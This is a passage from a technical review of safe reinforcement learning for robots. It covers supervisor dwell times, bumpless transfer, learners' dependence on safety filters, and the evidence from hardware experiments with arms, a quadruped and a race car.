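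The usual remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which each controller must stay in charge. *Stabilization of uncertain linear dynamics* (2023) gives a short proof that a long enough dwell time works. Suppose that under either controller the state (here the position and speed together) satisfies

$$\|x(t)\|\le C e^{-\mu t}\,\|x(0)\|.$$

The constant $\mu$ is the rate at which the state settles, and $C \ge 1$ allows for temporary growth first. If each controller stays in charge for a time $T$, the state after each period is at most $Ce^{-\mu T}$ times its earlier size. It therefore shrinks over time if

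$$T>\frac{\ln C}{\mu}.$$

For the mass, $C$ is about 2 and $\mu$ is 0.05 per second, so a dwell time of about 14 seconds is enough. Controllers with more damping would need much less. The condition is conservative, so a shorter dwell time may also work. In a simulation from *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), a similar formula gave a limit of 1.30 seconds, but instability appeared only below about 1.2. Delays in the control loop raised the limit.

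Even if switches are rare on average, two can follow each other quickly, so stability isn't guaranteed. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) therefore adds a strict minimum time between switches to an algorithm that already tries to switch as little as possible. Picking the right controller at every moment doesn't guarantee stability either. In an example in *Stabilization of uncertain linear dynamics*, the program identified the current conditions correctly in all but one interval, yet the system was unstable while those conditions were changing fast.

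A dwell time creates an obvious problem for rescues. If the learner has to stay in charge for at least a second, the supervisor can't intervene during that second. The rule should therefore apply only to the supervisor, which may take over at any moment but must then keep control for a minimum time. The learner's turn may now be too short for the state to settle, so the supervisor's turn has to make up for the temporary growth under both controllers. With constants $C_S$ and $C_L$, this requires

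$$T>\frac{\ln(C_S\,C_L)}{\mu}.$$

If both constants are 2, the supervisor's dwell time is twice as long as before. SEVI has no minimum dwell time and returns control as soon as the learner's proposals pass its tests.

The formula also assumes that the learner is stable, which nobody can guarantee for a half-trained network. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) uses a learned controller only if a test based on the data collected so far certifies it as stable, and otherwise uses a fallback controller. The method also calculates the dwell time from the data. But it applies to linear systems, for which such tests are much easier than for a neural network driving a legged robot.

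Engineers can also make switching too rare. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a laboratory cart-pole on which one controller swings the pole up and another balances it. According to the paper, careless switching can cause chattering, which wears out the motor and can destabilise the system. The first switching rule, based on an analysis of the states from which the balancing controller works, was too strict. In another test, the pole swung for 200 seconds without reaching a state in which switching was allowed.

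### A supervisor with memory

Some controllers remember past errors. A common design for holding a drone at a set height commands a vertical acceleration of

$$a_S=K_p\,e+K_i\int e\,dt,$$

where $e$ is the distance below the set height. The integral corrects persistent errors, such as those due to a heavy load, but it can also grow while the learner is flying. Suppose the learner keeps the drone 0.4 m below the supervisor's set height for 20 seconds, perhaps for a good reason. The integral reaches 8, and with $K_i = 0.5$ it adds 4 m/s² to the supervisor's command. If the supervisor then takes over, the drone shoots upward.

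Control engineers call a changeover without such a jolt a bumpless transfer. The standard method continuously adjusts the integral while the other controller is in charge, so that the supervisor's output always equals the command the robot is receiving. The first command after a takeover is then the same as the last one before it.

Starting the supervisor from the learner's last command is ideal for a routine changeover but could be disastrous in a rescue. If the learner is diving toward the ground, the supervisor would at first continue the dive and need time to reverse it. For rescues, it may be better to freeze the supervisor's integral term at the value it had when the supervisor was last in charge. The supervisor would then still correct for the heavy load but would not react to errors that built up under the learner.

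The supervisor's memory also causes problems in blending. Suppose the learner keeps commanding a downward acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and the supervisor's weight $k$ is 0.1. The supervisor's integral grows until its command is 4.5 m/s² upward, which exactly cancels the learner's in the blend, so a small $k$ doesn't limit the supervisor's influence in the long run. If $k$ then rises to 0.5, the blended command jumps from 0 to 2 m/s² upward.

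The same command in the same observed state now has different effects, depending on a number the learner doesn't receive as input. Cramer and colleagues avoid this in CHEQ by assuming that the supervisor has no internal state. For a supervisor with memory, one could give the learner the contents of that memory as an extra input, as CHEQ does with $k$.

### States the learner never saw

A good supervisor keeps the robot out of trouble, so the learner gets little practice at recovering from it. If a supervisor keeps a pole within 3 degrees of upright throughout training, the learner may balance the pole perfectly but fail when a bump tilts it 10 degrees, where the network has no data. In Zhang and colleagues' pendulum task, the composite policy kept its maximum score even after the supervisor weight had fallen below 1 percent, but these were ordinary trials, which don't show how the learner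 would handle a hard push.

A learner can also gradually forget what it learned about dangerous states, because they become rarer in its recent data as it improves. *FAITH* (2026) keeps records of earlier failures and near-failures and continues to train its safety networks on them.

The supervisor can leave some of the recovery to the learner. For instance, it could return control while the pole still leans 6 degrees, as long as it can still catch the pole if the learner fails. The learner can also practise in simulation from much worse starting states. A third option is to use a model to predict what would have happened if the robot had carried out a rejected command, and add that prediction to the training data. The learner then gets information about dangerous commands without trying them, but this information is only as accurate as the model.

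### Learners that rely on the safeguard

Even a learner that has visited the right states may not have learned to handle them without the safeguard. If the safeguard prevents every failure, unsafe commands can earn as much reward as safe ones.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested how often learners come to depend on such help. They trained 880 simulated controllers, ten for each combination of task and training method, and tested each finished controller 100 times, with and without the safeguard. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. The docking safeguard enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the spacecraft approached its target. A crude learner could thrust toward the target and rely on the safeguard to limit its speed, but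 without the safeguard it would arrive too fast and crash.

In some versions, the learner received a penalty whenever the safeguard intervened. The table shows results for PPO with two kinds of safeguard. One used fixed limits to decide when to intervene, and the other predicted whether a backup controller could still keep the system safe.

| Task | Safeguard | Penalty for interventions | Success with safeguard | Success without |
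|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Prediction | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Prediction | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | Prediction | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Prediction | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 2D | Fixed limits | No | 85% | 83% |
| Docking, 2D | Fixed limits | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| Docking, 3D | Prediction | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Prediction | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a safeguard always carries a risk that the learner will come to depend on it, though only some do. Even with the same task and method, the random seed can determine whether a learner becomes dependent. The penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out.

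Success rates can also hide a learner's dependence on the safeguard. With fixed limits and no penalty, the learners docked almost as often without the safeguard as with it. But without it, they broke the safety limits in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average trial. With the penalty, they broke them in about 1 step in 700. The two groups would have looked roughly equal if only successful dockings were counted.

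How well a learner performs without the safeguard also depends on which commands the program records for training. On the pendulum, PPO learners trained on their own commands did as well without the safeguard as with it. Learners trained on the safeguard's corrected commands as if these were their own kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the safeguard, which intervened about 28 times per trial, but for only 65 steps on average without it.

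Hamilton and colleagues found that, by their measure, the best way to train a controller to work without a safeguard was to train it without one and penalise violations directly. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real robot the supervisor is there to prevent those violations. If training has to be safe, they recommend using a safeguard and penalising interventions.

They left open how large the penalty should be. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied it for a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. A filter replaced each unsafe command with the closest safe one. The penalty was $\alpha$ times the squared size of the correction, so large corrections were penalized much more heavily than small ones. The highest possible score was 250.

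| Training | Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With filter | 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| With filter | 1 | 214 | 31 |
| With filter | 10 | 211 | 211 |
| With filter | 100 | 202 | 202 |
| Without filter or penalty | none | 200 | 222 |

With a small penalty, the learner depended on the filter almost completely. At $\alpha = 10$, the average score no longer dropped when the filter was removed, although scores varied much more without it. At $\alpha = 100$, the learner avoided corrections so strongly that it flew worse than it could have.

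However, all the learners broke the safety limits once the filter was gone, including those whose scores didn't drop. The limits were 5 percent tighter than the figure-of-eight path, so a drone that followed the path exactly would score well while violating them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on.

### Retiring the supervisor or keeping it

Several recent methods are designed to keep the safeguard in place permanently, so the learner's dependence on it is harmless as long as it keeps working. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same shielded policy during and after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in both phases, because the policy then learns to work with the filter and avoid unnecessary interventions.

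Adding a safeguard only after training can cause problems. A learner trained without the filter may keep trying to cross a limit while the filter keeps pushing it back, so the robot jerks back and forth. In the drone simulation, the learner trained without a filter or a penalty for violations dropped from 222 to 200 points when the filter was added, and its commands changed more abruptly than those of any learner trained with the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained learners in simulation and then flew them on a real drone with the filter on. Those trained with the filter scored up to 20 percent more than those trained without a filter or penalty. But a learner trained with only the penalty did nearly as well as the best of them.

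*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that a permanent safeguard need not limit what the learner can achieve, contrary to a common objection. The reasoning is simplest for an ideal filter, which never changes a safe command. The best safe policy would never trigger this filter, so it would earn the same reward with or without it. No policy could do better by issuing unsafe commands, because the filter would correct them.

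Real filters often block safe commands. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall can brake at 2 m/s², but its backup controller uses only 1 m/s². At 4 m from the wall, the vehicle could safely travel at 4 m/s, but the filter has to limit it to 2.8 m/s so that the backup can stop in time. A permanent safeguard also needs computing time and working sensors. The predictive filter made each training step in the first drone simulation about five times slower.

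Retiring the supervisor therefore makes the most sense when it is slow, expensive to run or dependent on equipment that won't be available later. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ends with the learner acting alone. At each step, the learner acts if the critic rates its command clearly higher than anything earlier in the trial. Otherwise, a random draw decides whether the learner or the supervisor acts. The learner's chance in this draw falls during the trial, for example from 50 percent at the first step to 18 percent at step 100, so the supervisor acts at most steps toward the end and can still bring the robot to its goal. Between trials, the program raises these chances until the learner always acts.

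Bolychev and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method reached the goal more often than the alternatives they tested, both during training and after the supervisor was removed. They also prove a lower limit on the learner's chance of reaching the goal alone, assuming, among other things, that the supervisor very probably reaches the goal and stays there. They acknowledge that performance may drop when the supervisor is removed. Their method doesn't enforce safety limits, so a robot could hit things on the way even if it reaches its goal every time.

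A simpler calculation shows why gradual random handover can provide good evidence about the learner before the supervisor is removed. Suppose the supervisor acts at each step with a fixed probability of 1 percent, whatever the state. It then has a 37 percent chance of never acting in a 100-step trial, and in those trials the learner is effectively alone. If only 5 percent of all trials fail, the learner's failure rate alone can't be more than $5/0.37$, or about 14 percent. With a probability of 0.1 percent per step, the limit would be about 5.5 percent.

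The failure rate is not a reliable measure of the learner when a trigger hands control to the supervisor, because the supervisor takes over in the trials where the learner is in trouble. A low failure rate may be due entirely to the supervisor. The number of takeovers is more informative, but even a long run without any wouldn't show how the learner would cope with a new load or a stronger wind.

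The engineers can lower $k$ to 0, so that the supervisor no longer pulls the robot toward its slower route, but keep it available for takeovers. For a robot that can injure someone or destroy itself, this seems a better default than removing the supervisor. The trigger then has to work with the finished learner, which may drive faster and closer to obstacles than the policies the engineers used to test the trigger. They should check again whether the supervisor can recover from the states this learner visits.

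## Results on physical robots

Most of the results so far come from simulators, where a crash damages nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested even their "physically safe" method only in simulation. Real robots have noisy sensors, delayed responses and parts that wear out, and someone has to reposition them after a failure.

Other policies were trained only in simulation and then tested on real robots. Rana and colleagues tested Bayesian Controller Fusion this way on a mobile robot and an arm, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did the same with their drone. Such tests show whether a finished policy still works on hardware, but they provide little evidence about safe exploration because the learner never controlled a real robot during training.

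### Robots that learned while running

In 2004, Rosenstein and Barto trained a real arm with seven joints. After 120 trials, the arm needed about 20 percent less effort than under the supervisor alone, averaged over five runs. The result shows that a learner can improve on its supervisor on hardware within a short session. It provides little evidence about safety, because the experiment measured effort, not failures.

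The polishing study by Cramer and colleagues is a harder test of blending. A Franka Panda arm, also with seven joints, had to polish a 3D-printed bridge evenly. Polishing removes material at a rate proportional to the pressing force times the speed along the surface, so the arm should keep both constant. The supervisor followed a path through seven points and held the tool with a fixed, untuned stiffness. The learner started untrained and chose the tool's next position, stiffness and damping 20 times per second.

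Training on a real arm required some changes to the software. A moving arm can't pause while the networks train, as a simulator can, so one program drove the arm while another trained the networks. Each step lasted 50 milliseconds, and the first program waited 33 of them before reading the sensors, so that the readings would reflect the command's effect. To reduce fluctuations in the supervisor weight, Cramer and colleagues doubled the number of critics to ten. They ran two training updates per step because steps were harder to collect on the real arm than in simulation.

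After eight hours and 250,000 steps, the arm polished well, with force and speed close to their targets. In that time it failed five times, each time breaking a limit on position, tilt, speed or force, which ended the trial. Each trial lasted at most 150 steps, so there were at least 1,667 trials, and at most 0.3 percent of them failed.

Wendl and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car received 60 commands per second, and both the motors and the motion-capture system that tracked it responded with a delay. The supervisor was a policy from a simulator, and the learner started from the same policy. Over five training runs, the car ended with roughly twice the supervisor's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout.

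They then repeated the experiment with a supervisor trained on about ten minutes of data recorded from the real car. The car again improved over five runs without exceeding its budget. This setup still depended on a simulator, because they had collected the recordings with the simulator-trained policy.

Mao and colleagues used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. The learner had also trained in simulation, where the target speed was 0.6 m/s. They set the target to 0.35 m/s on the real robot, so the learner had to adapt. It did so in 15-second episodes, with a model-based recovery controller ready to take over.

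Shithil and Liu ran the most extensive comparison. A Franka Research 3 arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a motherboard, using two cameras and a force sensor. The learner started with 50 recorded successful demonstrations. Shithil and Liu trained it with each of six methods in three separate three-hour sessions, for a total of 54 hours, and tested each resulting policy 50 times.

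| Study | Supervisor | Sharing | Training on the robot | Failures during training | Compared on the robot with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenstein and Barto, arm (2004) | Stable arm controller | Blending | 5 runs of 120 trials | No count | Supervisor | About 20% less effort |
| Cramer and colleagues, polishing arm (2025) | Path follower with untuned stiffness | Blending | 8 hours, apparently one run | 5 broken limits | Supervisor | Higher return than the supervisor |
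| Mao and colleagues, quadruped (2025) | Model-based recovery controller | Takeover | At least 20 episodes of 15 seconds | No count | Two versions of an earlier method | Learner walked safely alone in episode 20 |
| Wendl and colleagues, race car (2026) | Policy trained in simulation | Takeover | 5 runs | Average cost within budget, collisions not counted | Supervisor | About twice the supervisor's reward |
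| Shithil and Liu, USB insertion (2026) | Recovery policy trained on demonstrations | Takeover | 3 sessions of 3 hours | 15 unsafe events per session | Five other methods | 83% success |

The failure counts can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks define failure differently. The polishing arm was counted as failing whenever it left a narrow box around its path, even if it touched nothing. In the USB task, an unsafe event could be too much force on the connector or contact with a forbidden part of the motherboard. The tasks also differ in how often an ordinary mistake leads to a failure.

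### Whether failures fell

To find out how many failures a supervisor prevents, researchers have to train the same robot on the same task without one. Of the studies in the table, only the USB experiment did this.

| Method | Supervisor takes over when | Unsafe events per session | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | Never | 56 | 71% |
| SAC | Never | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | Never | 37 | 70% |
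| Recovery with an ordinary critic | Predicted risk is high | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without the uncertainty test | Predicted risk is high | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | Predicted risk or uncertainty is high | 15 | 83% |

SEVI adds the takeover system to SERL's training software, so SERL is the fairest baseline without a supervisor. With the takeover system, unsafe events fell from 56 to 15 per session, or by 73 percent, and the arm succeeded more often.

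Takeover alone accounts for only part of that improvement. Using an ordinary critic as the trigger, with the same recovery policy as in SEVI, still resulted in 35 unsafe events. A penalty for violations did about as well without any supervisor. The large drop, to 15 events, came when the supervisor also took over in situations where the critic had little evidence. That drop is much larger than the variation of 3 to 4 events between sessions, but each method was tested in only three sessions.

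These counts exclude the preparation. Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed trials to set the trigger's thresholds, and they needed more examples of failure to train the critic. They also recorded 200 demonstrations of recovery from near-failures. If all 50 failed trials took place on the real arm, SEVI would need more than one session to make up for them, since it had 41 fewer unsafe events per session than SERL. However, a person can stage a failure gently, while an untrained learner may ram the connector into the board.

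The trigger was also less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. In a separate test, it detected 82 percent of unsafe trials under the usual conditions, but only 57 percent with unfamiliar objects nearby or the cables laid out differently. An arm moved to a new workbench would therefore lose some protection until the critic had new data.

Shithil and Liu present speed as an advantage of their critic, which estimates both risk and uncertainty in a single pass. It took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, against 8.2 for an ensemble, but this made little difference here because the arm had 100 milliseconds between commands. The critic's better accuracy mattered more. The ensemble detected as many unsafe trials as the critic under the usual conditions but gave more false alarms, and it detected only 43 percent of unsafe trials under unfamiliar conditions.

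Li and colleagues also trained a real arm with Failure-Aware RL and report fewer failures that required a person to step in.

The polishing study makes such a comparison only in simulation, where Cramer and colleagues trained three learners ten times each. SAC without movement limits learned to polish but failed more than 6,000 times, even counting only the first violation in each trial. SAC with the real arm's limits, where a violation ended the trial, never learned the task properly and covered less than half of the workpiece in the first 300,000 steps. CHEQ, which had the same limits and a supervisor, failed 56 times and polished slightly better than SAC without limits.

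Cramer and colleagues describe the drop from over 6,000 failures to 56 as three orders of magnitude, but it is about two, a factor of roughly 100. The comparison also favours CHEQ because the unrestricted learner could continue after a violation, and nobody would train a real arm that way. The learner with limits is a better baseline, and it differs from CHEQ mainly in that it did not learn the task. A violation early on the path ended its trial, so it rarely got to practise the rest, whereas CHEQ's supervisor led the arm along the whole path from the start.

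On the race car, staying within the budget did not rule out collisions. The cost of touching a tyre was the car's kinetic energy,

$$E = \tfrac12 m v^2,$$

added up over the steps in which the car was too close to the tyre. Each step outside the arena cost 1. Hitting a tyre at 3 m/s therefore cost nine times as much per step as hitting it at 1 m/s, and a gentle touch cost almost nothing. This is a sensible way to measure damage. But Wendl and colleagues report the average cost over five runs and not the number of collisions, so the car may have touched the tyres many times. They also trained no other method on the car. A learner without a supervisor might have gone over budget, or it might have done nearly as well, since it would have started from the same competent policy.

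For the quadruped, Mao and colleagues compared Real-DRL with Phy-DRL, an earlier method that builds knowledge of the robot's physics into the learner. They tested two Phy-DRL policies, one trained only in simulation and one that continued to learn on the robot. Both had trained with random variations in friction and delay, a standard way to prepare a policy for differences between the simulator and the real robot. Only Real-DRL kept the robot's body height and forward speed within the safety limits.

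They then dropped loads of about 4 pounds on the robot's back, kicked it and pushed it from the side. They also added random errors to the learner's commands and let the robot's own software stall. The robot stayed safe under all three combinations they tried. This is good evidence that the system can handle disturbances the learner has never encountered. But the evidence consists of videos and plots of a few trials, with no failure count or stated number of repetitions, so it can't support their conclusion that Real-DRL "can always guarantee the safety of the real robot."

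### How much control the learner gained

The polishing arm was still mostly under its supervisor's control when it reached good performance. The learner's share of control was around 0.2, the lowest value the settings allowed. The five failures occurred under this cautious split, so they don't show how often the learner would have failed with more control.

In simulation, the learner's share rose to 1 during training and the polishing kept improving. On the real arm, Cramer and colleagues continued training well beyond the first eight hours, to about 930,000 steps. The learner's share rose, but the polishing didn't improve. They conclude that a small correction to the supervisor is enough for this task.

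If a small correction is enough, better tuning of the supervisor might have achieved much the same. Cramer and colleagues tested this in simulation, where an automatic search over 500 trials found a fixed stiffness and damping that worked much better than the untuned values. Tuning each of five sections of the bridge separately, with 500 trials per section, worked better still because the bridge curves more steeply at its ends. CHEQ outperformed the tuned fixed settings in simulation, but on the real arm they compared it only with the untuned supervisor. At 7.5 seconds per trial, the same 500-trial search would have taken about an hour of movement on the real arm. The search might have caused failures of its own, but the comparison would have been useful.

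The speed of the early progress is also unclear. Cramer and colleagues say that the arm outperformed its supervisor after 6,500 steps. But according to their settings, the learner sent random commands and did not train during the first 15,000 steps. Perhaps they started counting after this phase, or one of the numbers is wrong.

The quadruped study is the only recent one in the table that reports switching the supervisor off on the real robot. Mao and colleagues did so in episode 1 and again in episode 20, after about five minutes of walking. By episode 20 the learner walked safely on its own. This single success is weak evidence, because a learner that fails half its trials would still have a 50% chance of passing. Twenty or thirty episodes without the supervisor would have given much stronger evidence and taken only a few more minutes of walking, although each fall would have risked damaging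 the robot.

In the USB task, the recovery policy could only move the connector away from danger, so the learner had to do the insertion itself. In one typical session, takeovers became less frequent, and after 175 minutes the arm succeeded in 84 percent of trials, taking 7.6 seconds per insertion. With the ordinary critic, it reached 69 percent and took 11.4 seconds. Shithil and Liu don't report a test with the recovery policy switched off, so it isn't clear how many unsafe events the finished learner would cause without it.

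The race car also kept its supervisor, but it earned about twice the supervisor's reward, so the learner must have done much of the driving. Wendl and colleagues don't report how often the supervisor took over on the real car.

### Other protection on the robot

The supervisor was never the only thing protecting these robots. The polishing arm had to stay within these limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
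|---|---|
| Tool position | A box 10 cm wide, 80 cm long and 20 cm high |
| Tilt away from the polishing direction | 10 degrees about each of two axes |
| Speed | 0.5 m/s |
| Contact force | 25 newtons |
| Height during contact | At least 1 cm above the table |

The speed and force limits are well above what polishing requires. In the simulated version, the targets were 0.05 m/s and 5 newtons, so the arm could reach ten times the target speed or five times the target force before the program stopped it. The program ends a trial only after the arm has broken a limit, and the supervisor was meant to reduce how often this happens.

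The learner also did not control the motors directly. A separate controller turned its commands into joint torques that made the arm behave like a damped spring. If the learner aimed 1 cm below the surface with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the arm would press with about 5 newtons. A stiff industrial arm given the same target could gouge the workpiece. The low failure count is therefore partly due to this controller, which would have protected the arm with any learner.

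The USB arm had a similar layer, since its learner commanded the position and orientation of the gripper. Force thresholds and forbidden zones defined some of the unsafe events, and people labelled others. Shithil and Liu aim to reduce constant human monitoring, with resets and corrections, which they describe as one of the main burdens of this kind of training.

The quadruped's software included a predictive controller for basic motion, so the learner didn't have to work out how to stand from scratch. The race car drove in an enclosed area with tyres as obstacles, which do less damage in a collision than walls.

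The robot's computer can also limit a supervisor. Mao and colleagues wrote a fast solver for the feedback law that Real-DRL computes at each takeover, and timed it on four computers using the calculation from their simulated quadruped. It took 14 milliseconds on a desktop PC, 36 on a small computer made for robots and 150 on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A standard solver took 509 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. At 0.35 m/s, the robot would walk about 5 cm before the fast solver finished on the Raspberry Pi and 18 cm before the standard one did. The gap between the inner and outer safety limits has to cover that delay, so a slower computer leaves the learner less room to explore.
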